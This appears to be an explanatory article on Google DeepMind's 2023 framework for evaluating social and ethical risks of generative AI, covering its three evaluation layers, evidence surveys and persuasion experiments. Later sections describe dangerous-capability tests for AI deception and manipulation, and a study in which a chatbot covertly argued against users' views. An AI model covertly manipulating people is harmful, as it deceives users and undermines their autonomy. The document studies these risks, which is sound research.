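# Google DeepMind's 2023 framework for evaluating the social and ethical risks of generative AI

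## What did Google DeepMind publish in October 2023?

On 19 October 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory, published *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a blog post by its researchers Laura Weidinger and William Isaac. The post is a short summary of a much longer paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of generative AI systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Marchal and colleagues. Both set out a framework for finding out whether systems such as chatbots and image generators harm people.

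The central claim is that tests of a model by itself cannot show that it is safe. Weidinger and Isaac use misinformation as their example. A laboratory test can measure how often a chatbot gives false answers, but whether anyone believes those answers depends on what they call context, meaning who is using the chatbot, for what purpose, and in what setting. They regard tests of the model as central to any safety assessment but want to add two layers of evaluation. The first covers what happens to people when they use a system, and the second covers what happens to society, the economy and the natural environment once many people use it.

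The post also covers who should carry out which evaluations and reports a survey of existing ones. Weidinger and Isaac found three gaps. Few evaluations covered users or society as well as the model, many kinds of harm had hardly any tests, and most tests covered only text.

The post lists thirteen authors for the paper, with Weidinger first and Isaac last. Google DeepMind's publication record lists twelve, leaving out Jackie Kay, and has a differently worded abstract. The paper went online on 18 October, the day before the post, and a revised version followed on 31 October.

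### The basic terms, and the steps of an evaluation

A *generative AI system* is a model that produces text, images, audio or video, together with any filters its developer has added. Because of these filters, a finished product may block an answer that the model alone would have given. *Modality* means the form of an input or output (text, image, audio or video). Harm can depend on how modalities are combined. In the paper's example, a caption about a bad smell is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people, so testing the caption alone would miss the difference.

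A *safety evaluation* measures a system's risks of harm, or the harm it has already done, and judges the result against some standard. The most common tool is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are popular largely because they are fairly cheap and a developer can rerun them after every change to a model. The thirteen researchers' survey of evaluations also included red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, and studies of people using a system.

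An evaluation aimed at a particular harm has four steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a harm, for example bias in an image generator.
2. "Bias" is too broad to count, so the evaluator turns it into something observable, such as how often the system draws a woman when the prompt asks for a nurse. Researchers call this step *operationalisation*.
3. The evaluator takes the measurement, by running the prompts and having people or software label the pictures.
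4. The evaluator judges the result.

The last step is hard because it requires a value judgement. If nine in ten pictures of nurses show women, deciding whether that is too many means choosing a comparison, such as an even split or the real share of women among nurses, and further measurement can't settle that choice. The second step also involves value judgements. Weidinger and Isaac observe that tests of how systems represent people usually look for stereotyped links between gender and occupation. A system could pass every such test and still demean people for their religion or age.

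The term *sociotechnical* in the paper's title describes an approach that treats a technology and the people and institutions that use it as one system. The term and most of the paper's argument predate generative AI.

### Where the idea came from

The framework's closest predecessor is *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which sorted 21 risks into six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage, and marked each risk as either observed or anticipated. Six of the 2023 paper's thirteen authors had worked on it. The 2021 paper deliberately left out images and sound, as well as most harms that arise in building a model, such as the working conditions of the people who label training data. The 2023 paper also has six areas of harm, but it covers images and sound and includes exploitative labour.

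The 2021 team had already written that benchmarks existed for only some of the risks they listed, and had called for research on how to measure the rest. They also asked for methods that language-model developers did not normally use. One was ethnography, in which researchers observe people at work, and their example was a study of predictive policing tools in the New Delhi police force. Another was experiments on how people respond to powerful chatbots. Such experiments were rare, partly because academic researchers had little access to these systems. The call to study users and settings therefore predates the three-layer framework. The 2023 paper added a structure for this work and a count of how little of it anyone had done.

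*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that collects risks from many published lists, used a later version of the taxonomy as its starting framework, partly because that version and its related papers were among the most cited in the field.

The sociotechnical part of the argument has a clear precedent in research on fairness. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) criticised computer scientists who tried to build fairness into an algorithm while ignoring the institution around it. Its main example is software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The designer may guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage if the court applies certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But in most places the score is only a recommendation to a judge. If the judge follows it only some of the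 time, the real cut-offs shift and the guarantee weakens. If she overrides it more readily in some kinds of case than in others, the guarantee may not hold at all, even though the software is unchanged. Selbst and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for this failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold.

The 2023 post makes nearly the same argument as Selbst and colleagues, but about safety instead of fairness, and a chatbot's user instead of the judge. Selbst and colleagues wrote that humans and machines are both necessary "to make any technology work as intended", and Weidinger and Isaac used the same phrase about solving social and technical problems together.

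The idea that safety is a property of whole systems comes from engineering. Aerospace engineers developed an approach called system safety in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, has been its best-known advocate in the age of software. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she recalls that she came to the field through a call from an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, about a week into her first academic job. He wanted help with a torpedo that had 15 microprocessors. When she told him it sounded like a reliability problem, he replied that it was a safety problem and that nobody else would help.

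That distinction runs through her book *Engineering a Safer World*. Reliability is the probability that a part will do what its specification requires, and an engineer can establish it for a single valve on a test bench. But Leveson argues that nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve, and that calling the valve "safe" means nothing without knowing what it is connected to. Older safety engineering concentrated on parts that break, while Leveson is concerned with accidents in which the parts interact badly, sometimes when none of them has failed. In one of her examples, the Mars Polar Lander's software mistook sensor noise for a landing and shut down the descent engines too early.

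In their abstract, Weidinger, Marchal and their eleven colleagues credit system safety with the insight that "context determines whether a given capability causes harm". Comparing the model to the valve supports well their argument that testing one component cannot settle whether the whole system is safe. The comparison is less helpful for their argument that models should also be tested in context, because an engineer has drawings of the plant, whereas the developer of a general-purpose chatbot often cannot predict where people will install it or what they will ask it to do. The researchers accept that this makes it hard to know which contexts to test.

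Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) had already applied this kind of thinking to generative AI four months earlier. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* proposed a similar division after workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. It separated what an evaluator can test in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it, from what has to be studied among people and in society. The first group has seven categories, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, and the second has five, including labour and creativity, and the concentration of authority.

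Solaiman and colleagues' framework overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's, and each group cites the other (Solaiman and colleagues do so in a later revision). The chief difference is that Solaiman and colleagues have one broad category for people and society, while the Google DeepMind researchers separate the person using a system from the wider world. This refinement is useful because the two need different methods. For example, an experiment with a few hundred volunteers can show whether people trust a chatbot too much, but it can't show how chatbots affect the labour market.

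### The dates around the UK summit

The post appeared about two weeks before the first AI Safety Summit, which took place on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In September, the British technology secretary had asked leading developers to describe their safety practices, and six of them did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). Google DeepMind was one of the six, and its submission came out eight days after the post.

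In the submission, Google DeepMind (2023) defined evaluation broadly, to include a system's benefits and harms after release as well as its performance on tasks. The company listed benchmarks, user evaluations and impact assessments among the available approaches, roughly one for each layer of the framework. Its account of its own practice was narrower. Its evaluations of the language models it had already deployed focused on content safety and on fairness and inclusion, and it was developing new tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. The company added that most of the letter dealt with model-level safeguards.

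Some of that emphasis probably reflects the questions, which were about the most advanced models. The submission also gave an example of wider tracking, in which the company had followed how scientists were using AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Google DeepMind said that evaluation outside the laboratory is difficult because practical and legal obstacles stand in the way of some tests in real settings, such as tests with customers using a live model. Still, the submission describes a company that was mostly practising narrow evaluation despite having endorsed the broad view.

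### What the post leaves out of the paper

Weidinger and Isaac had to leave most of the long paper out of their summary. They kept the three layers, the division of responsibility among developers and outside parties, and the three gaps. They also kept the link to a public list of existing evaluations and invited readers to add to it. They kept misinformation from the risk areas the paper covers in detail, but left out dangerous information and the misrepresentation of social groups.

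The post's largest cut from the paper is the discussion of what evaluation cannot do. The post's subtitle describes a framework for "comprehensively evaluating" risks. The paper also uses the word "comprehensive" freely, but it has a section headed "Evaluation is incomplete", on why some harms will always escape testing, and another on the value judgements that go into every test. The post keeps little of this beyond a remark that using large models to evaluate other models has "important limitations".

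The post also omits two points that bear directly on developers. In the paper, the thirteen researchers ask that people independent of the developer carry out some evaluations, and that the content of those tests be kept from the teams building the model, because a team that knows a test will tend to optimise for it. They also write that an organisation deploying AI must be able to delay or stop a release, or suspend a system already in use, until it has resolved the concerns. In the post, Weidinger and Isaac give outside parties the leading role in studying effects on society and urge everyone to collaborate, but they do not ask for independence from the developer, and they do not mention halting a release or any other consequence of a bad result.

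Google DeepMind corrected the post once, on 1 November 2023, when it adjusted the colours in two of the bar charts of survey results "to better represent the original data". It reported no change to the numbers.

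## How does the three-layer framework work?

The framework's three layers are capability evaluation, which examines the AI system and its parts; human interaction evaluation, which examines the people who use the system or come across its output; and systemic impact evaluation, which examines the society, economy or natural environment around them. The same harm can appear at all three layers, so Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to define a separate measure of it for each. For dangerous biological information, that could mean assessing whether a model will produce it, how hard it is for a malicious person to get and use it, and how a substance made with its help might spread.

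### Capability

Despite its name, the capability layer covers more than what a model can do. Evaluators may also search the training data for private information, check whether a filter blocks too much material about certain groups, or measure how much energy the model uses to answer a prompt.

In human annotation, people judge a model's outputs against written criteria, such as whether an image is violent. Much automated testing depends on these judgements because developers usually calibrate automated scoring against them. The main weakness is how evaluators choose and treat annotators. Annotators are rarely representative of the public, and evaluators often merge their answers into a single "correct" label, which hides disagreement by minorities. Paying annotators by the task also rewards rushing.

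Benchmarks tend to be narrow. One test of harmful stereotypes counted associations between pairs of words, but some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". A model can also do well on one benchmark and badly on another that supposedly tests the same thing. If the answers were in the model's training data, it may score well only because it has memorised them.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, can uncover problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but it depends on the testers' imagination and skill. Weidinger and colleagues note that people typically find new failures after public release, however much red teaming a developer has done.

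### Human interaction

Evaluation at this layer always needs human participants. Some researchers have proposed simulating them, but in 2023 Weidinger and colleagues considered those methods too immature to guide decisions about developing a system. The participants can be annotators as well as users, because the layer also covers harm to annotators whose job exposes them to disturbing output.

A behavioural experiment changes one thing under controlled conditions, such as how human-like a chatbot seems, and measures the effect on people, such as how much they trust it. Tight control makes the cause clearer but the result less certain to hold outside the laboratory. Experiments with few participants can also miss small effects, which may matter a great deal once millions of people use a system.

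User researchers interview people, survey them or watch them work to find out whether a particular product does its job and for whom. Their findings often do not apply to other products. Companies have mostly used this research to improve their products, and they seldom publish what they learn about risks. Weidinger and colleagues suggest having companies' existing user research teams evaluate safety too. This seems one of their more practical proposals, since the staff and equipment are already there.

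Passive monitoring means observing what people do on a live platform. For example, researchers found lasting changes in the skill and playing style of people who had practised the board game Go with an AI teacher. Researchers can monitor people for a long time in real conditions, but without an intervention they can rarely tell what caused a change.

Studying users can harm them. Weidinger and colleagues point out that product tests often escape the ethical scrutiny that psychology experiments receive, and that some of these tests have damaged users' well-being. In a later talk on the framework, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems*, Weidinger listed consent and the representativeness of participants among the open problems.

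### Systemic impact

Some harms don't show up in any single conversation. If many writers rely on the same model, writing as a whole may become more uniform even if each text is good. The system under study may also be small, such as one hospital.

One method is a staged release or pilot, in which an institution adopts the technology while researchers watch closely. But a pilot may not predict what happens at scale. For example, a worker whose chatbot doubles her writing speed has an advantage over people without one, but that advantage may vanish when everyone has the same tool. A realistic pilot also exposes real people to a system whose safety is still in question.

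Impact assessments can take place before or after deployment. After deployment, researchers can use real data, such as employment figures, but they have to separate the effect of AI from other influences. Their findings also arrive too late to change the original decision to release the system.

Forecasts and simulations come early enough to influence that decision, but they depend heavily on assumptions. For example, a forecaster can compare a model's abilities with the tasks in a clerk's job and conclude that the job is highly exposed to AI. The comparison doesn't show whether AI will make the clerk more productive or put them out of work.

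### How the layers fit together

Evaluation takes in more context as it moves from capability to human interaction to systemic impact, but Weidinger and Isaac call the boundaries between these layers "a matter of degree". Red teaming, for instance, is normally a capability test, because it shows whether someone can make the model misbehave. If the evaluator also records how much effort the attack took and where the attacker got stuck, the same session is also a study of human interaction. The layers also influence each other, since the opinions of annotators, who belong to a particular society, help to shape the model.

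Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers by importance, and they say evaluators can work on all of them at once. Before a release, one team could inspect training data while another studies how people come to trust chatbots and a third looks at the economic effects of comparable technologies.

In their case study, Weidinger and colleagues write that nobody can measure harm to society empirically until a system is in use. A developer deciding whether to release a model will therefore usually have direct evidence about the model, some evidence about users, and only forecasts about society. They recognise the general problem, which they call Collingridge's dilemma: evaluators can influence a technology most when it is new, but have the best information about it later. They recommend evaluating repeatedly, including after release.

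### The misinformation case: testing the output

The paper's worked example is misinformation. It begins at the capability layer with factual accuracy, for which several benchmarks already existed.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of questions designed to catch "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers a model has learned by imitating human writing. The questions require no specialist knowledge, so a poor score is a clear warning, but a model that does well may still give false answers about medicine or law, as the paper introducing the benchmark acknowledges.

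*FActScore* (2023) describes a test for longer answers. The evaluator breaks an answer into "atomic facts", each a single piece of information, and checks every one against a chosen source. The score for one answer is:

score = facts that the source supports ÷ all facts in the answer

The model's overall score is the average across the prompts it answers. If a biography contains 20 atomic facts and the source supports 15 of them, it scores 0.75. A biography with only four facts, all supported, scores 1. The measure captures precision but not completeness, so a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining difficult questions. The result also depends on the source, because a true statement counts against the model if the source doesn't support it.

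Some false outputs are unlikely to deceive anyone, and Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a realistic video of a cat scuba diving. A genuine photograph can also deceive people when someone uses it as evidence for a false claim. Weidinger and colleagues therefore add two more things to measure at this layer.

Evaluators can assess generated content for credibility and social relevance. Automated scores can measure how closely a generated image resembles real ones, but some of these scores match human perception poorly. Social relevance matters because a fake video of police brutality, for example, may do more damage just before an election than at another time. Weidinger and colleagues have no metric for social relevance and suggest that fact-checkers and journalists draw up criteria. They add that the best test would be to study how people react to the content, which belongs to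 the human interaction layer.

### The misinformation case: testing people

At the human interaction layer, evaluators can test whether a system deceives people, for example by asking them to tell synthetic content from human work or false claims from true ones. To study persuasion, they can compare people's beliefs or behaviour before and after using a system.

Weidinger and colleagues also wanted researchers to test a possible side effect of safeguards. If a platform labels some content as fake, people may assume the unlabelled content is genuine, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* describes the original experiments, which involved 6,739 US residents and ordinary false headlines. With no labels, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false stories. When some false stories carried a warning, the figure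 fell to 16.1% for those stories but rose to 36.2% for the false stories without one. Adding "true" labels to some of the true stories removed the problem, and willingness to share unlabelled false stories fell to 26.9%.

Labels reading "AI-generated" would not necessarily have the same effect, because they describe where content came from, not whether it is true. The evidence since then is mixed. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed nearly 2,000 Americans a mix of true and false headlines, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less willing to believe or share it, even when it was true, but there was no significant spillover onto unlabelled headlines. One possible reason is that the label's effect on the headlines that carried it was less than a third of the effect of a "false"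 label, so readers may not have inferred much from its absence.

The side effect did appear with images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge social media posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated pictures. People correctly rejected false claims with AI-generated pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture was labeled and 82.1% of the time when it was not. But people in the groups that saw labels more often believed false claims with human-made pictures and more often doubted true claims with AI-generated ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

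These effects are small, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites some studies finding that AI labels help against misinformation and others finding that they increase belief in unlabeled misleading content. Still, the image experiment is a good argument for having this layer, because a technical test could have shown whether the labels were accurate but not that people would treat a missing label as a sign of truth.

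### The misinformation case: testing society

To evaluate systemic impact, Weidinger and colleagues propose tracking public trust in the media across whole populations, as researchers have done for social media. They also propose measuring how much synthetic or false content people encounter, and testing whether watermarks and other detection methods can identify it.

The most concrete example is a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) examined whether people were taking those questions to ChatGPT instead. Comparing the number of posts before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would not have been enough, because weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. They then dropped to 40,000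 within six months of the release.

The researchers therefore compared Stack Overflow with four websites where they expected ChatGPT to have less effect. They chose a Russian and a Chinese programming site because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in those countries, and two mathematics forums because ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. The result is an estimate of ChatGPT's effect, provided that all the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends. The estimate was −0.17 on the model's roughly logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 16% (1 − e^−0.17). The estimate for questions alone was smaller and was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

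*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), the published version, put the fall at 15% on average and 25% after six months. The researchers regard the larger figure as a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China still reached ChatGPT and the comparison sites probably lost posts too.

They also found no significant change in the votes that posts received, and similar declines among novices and experts, so ChatGPT was not just replacing poor or beginner-level posts. Later data suggest a more uneven loss. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed the site until 2025 and used an AI model to classify a sample of Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years after its release,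 while advanced questions rose from 15% to almost 54%. These figures are shares, not counts, and the study has no comparison sites, so it is weaker evidence about cause. The two findings are compatible, since simple questions can attract many votes and experts can ask them too.

The Stack Overflow study is a convincing example of systemic evaluation, but it measures how much knowledge people share in public, not how much false content circulates or how many people believe it. The case study therefore begins with false statements and ends with a related but different harm, so it is hard to see how an evaluator would combine the results into one judgement about misinformation.

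### Who should evaluate what

Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to do the work. The company that builds the model is mainly responsible for the capability layer, because it knows and controls the system. The company that builds an application on top of the model is mainly responsible for the human interaction layer. Governments and other third parties, such as civic groups, take the lead on systemic impact. They have expertise in areas like finance and public health, and governments have a duty to protect the public over the long term.

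Every group involved has some responsibility at every layer. For example, independent auditors can test capabilities, and Weidinger and Isaac name "designated public authorities" alongside application developers at the human interaction layer. The longer paper gives those developers the main role at that layer but says third parties may be well placed to test applications in high-stakes fields.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a study that repeats the three layers, shows how the division could work along a supply chain. In its example, a cloud provider offers a model to another company for answering questions in education. The provider should test the model's capabilities and whether it suits that use, considering how people are likely to interact with it. If the other company adapts the model and offers it to students, that company must check that the finished assistant is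 safe in an educational setting.

One company often builds both the model and the application, which gives it the main responsibility for two of the three layers. It may also hold much of the evidence for the third, systemic impact. Weidinger and colleagues observe that records of how customers use a product would be valuable for studying this layer, and that application developers may be the only ones with access to them. Governments and civic groups would lead on systemic impact, where they may depend most on companies for data.

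### What the framework leaves open

Weidinger and colleagues ask evaluators to integrate the results from all three layers, but they give no rule for doing so when the results conflict. Suppose a new chatbot makes more factual errors than the old one, but users check its answers more carefully and fewer users are misled, while national surveys show that trust in the news is falling. The framework offers no way to decide whether the new chatbot is safer.

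If two evaluations of the same concept disagree, Weidinger and colleagues advise evaluators to suspect that the tests use different definitions of the harm. This advice is useful for comparing two benchmarks of factual accuracy, but less useful for comparing layers, which are supposed to measure different things. They also warn against carelessly merging many results into one score, because a good average can hide a faulty test or poor performance for one group of people.

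*Branching Out* (2025) presents a more explicit procedure, "measurement trees", which combine results from benchmarks, red teaming and field tests into a single risk score for how valid and reliable a system is. The method was still at a pilot stage, and the paper avoids ranking models by their scores because the scores did not yet account for measurement uncertainty. None of the three kinds of test measures effects on society at large, so the method does not address the hardest part of combining results, which is including those effects.

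The 2023 paper deliberately sets no thresholds for an acceptable result. A threshold rests on a value judgement, so Weidinger and colleagues think it is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable institution or process. They mention expert groups, democratic institutions, and fair deliberation centred on the people the system may affect.

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" argues that the threshold for acceptable performance depends on how a model is used. A factual error rate that is tolerable in a creative writing tool may be unacceptable in a news application. Developers should therefore run general tests early and publish the results, so that companies building on the model can judge whether it suits their purpose.

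Both reasons are sound, but they leave a practical problem for general-purpose models. The developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of its uses exist, and Weidinger and colleagues propose no provisional standard for that decision. They do say that evaluation "must have real consequences", meaning that evaluators should have enough resources and that their findings should reach decision-makers in time. But they don't specify any result that would require an organisation to delay or stop a release.

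## Why might testing a model by itself be too narrow?

The argument against relying on model tests alone has four steps:

1. Harm happens to people, institutions and the natural environment.
2. Whether something a model can do leads to harm depends on context.
3. Tests of the model leave most of that context out.
4. Such tests therefore cannot, by themselves, establish that a system is safe.

Weidinger and colleagues therefore treat a capability test as a proxy, an early sign of harm that may or may not follow. Harm may also occur without any faulty component for a test to find, as in some of the accidents Leveson describes.

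Some invented numbers show how much context can matter. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 50 errors. In a medical tool, users believe 80% of the errors, so 40 false beliefs follow. In a tool for writing fiction, users believe only 10%, so 5 false beliefs follow. The calculation is:

false beliefs = answers × error rate × share of errors that users believe

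A benchmark of factual accuracy would give the model the same score in both cases. Even if the developer cut the medical tool's error rate to 1%, users would still form 8 false beliefs, more than the fiction tool produces at 5%. The formula may also be too simple, because people who find a tool reliable may stop checking its answers. A more accurate model could then raise the share of errors that users believe.

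The argument's third step is the easiest to dispute, because testers can put some context into a test, for instance by writing prompts the way a worried patient would. But they can't learn from the model's answers whether patients will believe 80% of the errors or 10%. Capability tests are still necessary, since nobody could calculate the number of false beliefs without knowing the error rate. But if the argument is right, a good test result isn't enough to conclude that a product is safe.

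### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

Weidinger and colleagues wanted to see how much existing work went beyond testing the model by itself, so they collected every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. They included an evaluation only if the publication reported results for a generative AI system.

Of the evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues found, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% tested human interaction and 5.3% tested systemic impact. They call the shortage of the last two kinds the context gap. About 75% of the evaluations covered text, four covered audio and none covered video.

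Coverage was limited even for popular subjects. The survey included 83 evaluations of representation harms, which occur when a system stereotypes, misrepresents or ignores a group of people. Sixty of them covered only text, and 17% looked at links between binary gender and occupation. There was no way to test whether systems that generate speech do better in some accents than in others, although researchers had documented such disparities in speech recognition.

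All thirteen authors and three more colleagues then repeated the exercise more systematically in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched academic databases and the websites of AI policy organisations, read developers' technical documents, followed citations and invited submissions. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and identified the same three gaps.

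The follow-up survey is more careful than the first but doesn't independently confirm it, because the same people did most of the work on both and the two searches ended only about two months apart. The later figure for tests of gender and occupation was 23% of 95 evaluations, but this doesn't show a trend, because the search method had changed and the category explicitly included toxic content. Both surveys describe the field at the end of 2023 and are now out of date.

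### What the counts are worth

The percentages are shares of publications, so a benchmark that one researcher assembled in a week counts as much as a national study of employment. Rauh and colleagues did not check the quality of the publications they included, and they warn that inclusion is not an endorsement.

There is also no correct share of capability tests to compare the figures with. Benchmarks are narrow, so a thorough evaluator might need dozens of them for every good study of users. A field in which 85% of evaluations tested capability could therefore, in principle, be healthy.

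The survey's inclusion rule left out methods that nobody had yet applied to generative AI. Weidinger and colleagues' misinformation case relies on an effect found in experiments on warning labels and false headlines, but the original experiments would not have qualified because their headlines were not AI-generated. Existing tests for harmful video were excluded for the same reason. The rule probably reduced the counts for human interaction and systemic impact most, since social scientists had studied persuasion, trust and labour markets for decades without generative AI.

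The 2024 search also missed unpublished company tests. Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have assessed a harm even where they found no evaluation of it. Companies keep both user research and capability tests private, so it is hard to say which way this omission skews the percentages. The search covered only publications in English.

The zeros are more informative than the percentages, because if no published test existed for generated video, an outside evaluator had nothing ready to use, whatever companies were doing privately. The context gap was very likely real, since it would take a great many unpublished user studies to close a nine-to-one ratio. But the surveys can't show how large the gap was or how much harm went undetected because of it.

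### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Adding tests helps only if they are valid, meaning that they measure what they are said to measure. The benchmark that counted "Norwegian" and "salmon" as a stereotype was a poor measure of harmful stereotyping, because a model could get a worse score for learning a harmless association.

Weidinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a test can fail. It lacks internal validity if it captures only part of the harm it is meant to measure. It lacks external validity if its results are sound for the cases tested but don't carry over to new ones. The argument about context mostly concerns external validity. A benchmark can accurately measure a model's errors on the benchmark's questions and still be a poor guide to what happens when the model is used in a clinic.

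Reusing old tests makes the problem worse. Researchers built the Winogender and WinoBias benchmarks to check whether a language model can work out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on stereotypes about jobs. Developers then adopted them as standard measures of social bias in general, and their pairing of gender and occupation, which made sense for pronouns, also inspired tests of image generators. This reuse helps to explain why so many of the evaluations in the surveys covered the same topics.

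Developers can also convert speech or images into text and apply existing text tests, which Weidinger and colleagues recommend as a first step. But a transcript loses sarcasm, and it can't show that a system has cloned a real person's voice. Image-captioning software also introduces errors. For example, if it tends to describe people on motorcycles as men, it will distort any measurement of gender bias in the images.

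### Models that lack a dangerous capability

Context may not matter if a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that can't provide useful information about making a pathogen won't help anyone make one, whatever product they are using. This is a good reason to test capabilities early, and Google DeepMind had argued for doing so about five months before it published the three-layer framework.

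The earlier post, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), summarised a proposal by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people or designing weapons. They would also test for alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended or is prone to using its abilities to cause harm. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a system as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is poorly aligned.

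In effect, the rule assumes the worst plausible context when the real one is unknown. This is sensible for rare catastrophes, because the first evidence from real use may be the catastrophe itself. An early result can also affect whether and how the developer continues training the model.

A model that fails a test of a whole attack may seem safe but still contribute the part that an attacker lacks. Shevlane points out that the model doesn't need every skill the attack requires, because users, hired workers or other AI systems can provide the rest.

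Other harms can occur even when a model has no dangerous capabilities. Weidinger and colleagues list overreliance, in which people become emotionally or materially dependent on a model, and give the loss of critical thinking skills as an example. Tests for dangerous capabilities would not detect this problem, because an accurate and helpful assistant could cause it, and its helpfulness might make the problem worse.

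Manipulation is on Shevlane's list of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator could look for manipulative cues in transcripts alone, but needs human participants to find out whether manipulation changes what people believe or do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, separates "propensity" from "efficacy". Propensity concerns the manipulative process, including the model's use of manipulative cues, and efficacy concerns the outcome for the person. The researchers ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

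Shevlane acknowledged that model evaluation might miss some risks because they "depend too heavily on factors external to the model", so the two Google DeepMind posts are compatible. Capability tests are most convincing for a small set of extreme harms that require rare skills, and much less convincing for harms that an ordinary, competent model can cause.

### Cost, delay and incompleteness

A more practical objection is that studies of people are slow and expensive, and that effects on society appear only after release. Weidinger and colleagues accept both points and describe a trade-off between realism and cost, with long, local studies of real use at one end and automated benchmarks at the other.

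The DeepMind researchers suggest combining early forecasts and pilots with continued monitoring. For a general-purpose model, they suggest mapping "critical user journeys", the steps a person would take to reach a goal with a product, starting with high-risk uses. They also cite a safety engineering principle that hazards are much more expensive to fix the later they are found.

This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the delay. Small effects spread over many people can go unnoticed for years. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of social media and teenage eating disorders, a link people suspected long before there was evidence for it.

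The DeepMind researchers also concede that evaluation is always incomplete, because people can't design tests for failures they haven't imagined and some tests would cause harm. Checking whether a product works equally well for different groups, for example, may require recording sensitive facts about its users. Some communities may prefer to be left out if taking part means surveillance.

Value judgements go into every test, and they affect surveys of tests too. Rauh and colleagues note that most of their team were born in Europe or the United States and that this probably shaped what they looked for. Because these limits apply at all three layers, they are no reason to go back to testing models alone, but they do weaken any claim that a system has passed a complete safety evaluation.

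### A check against experiments on persuasion

Persuasion is a useful test of the argument because researchers have now measured it in several settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

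The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

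Other results from the same experiments show that the effect depended on the setting. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The underlying models were just as capable, but under these limits they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

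What people know about a chatbot can also change its effect on them. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its estimated effect on each of the 60 policy issues by at least 2 points.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

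Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

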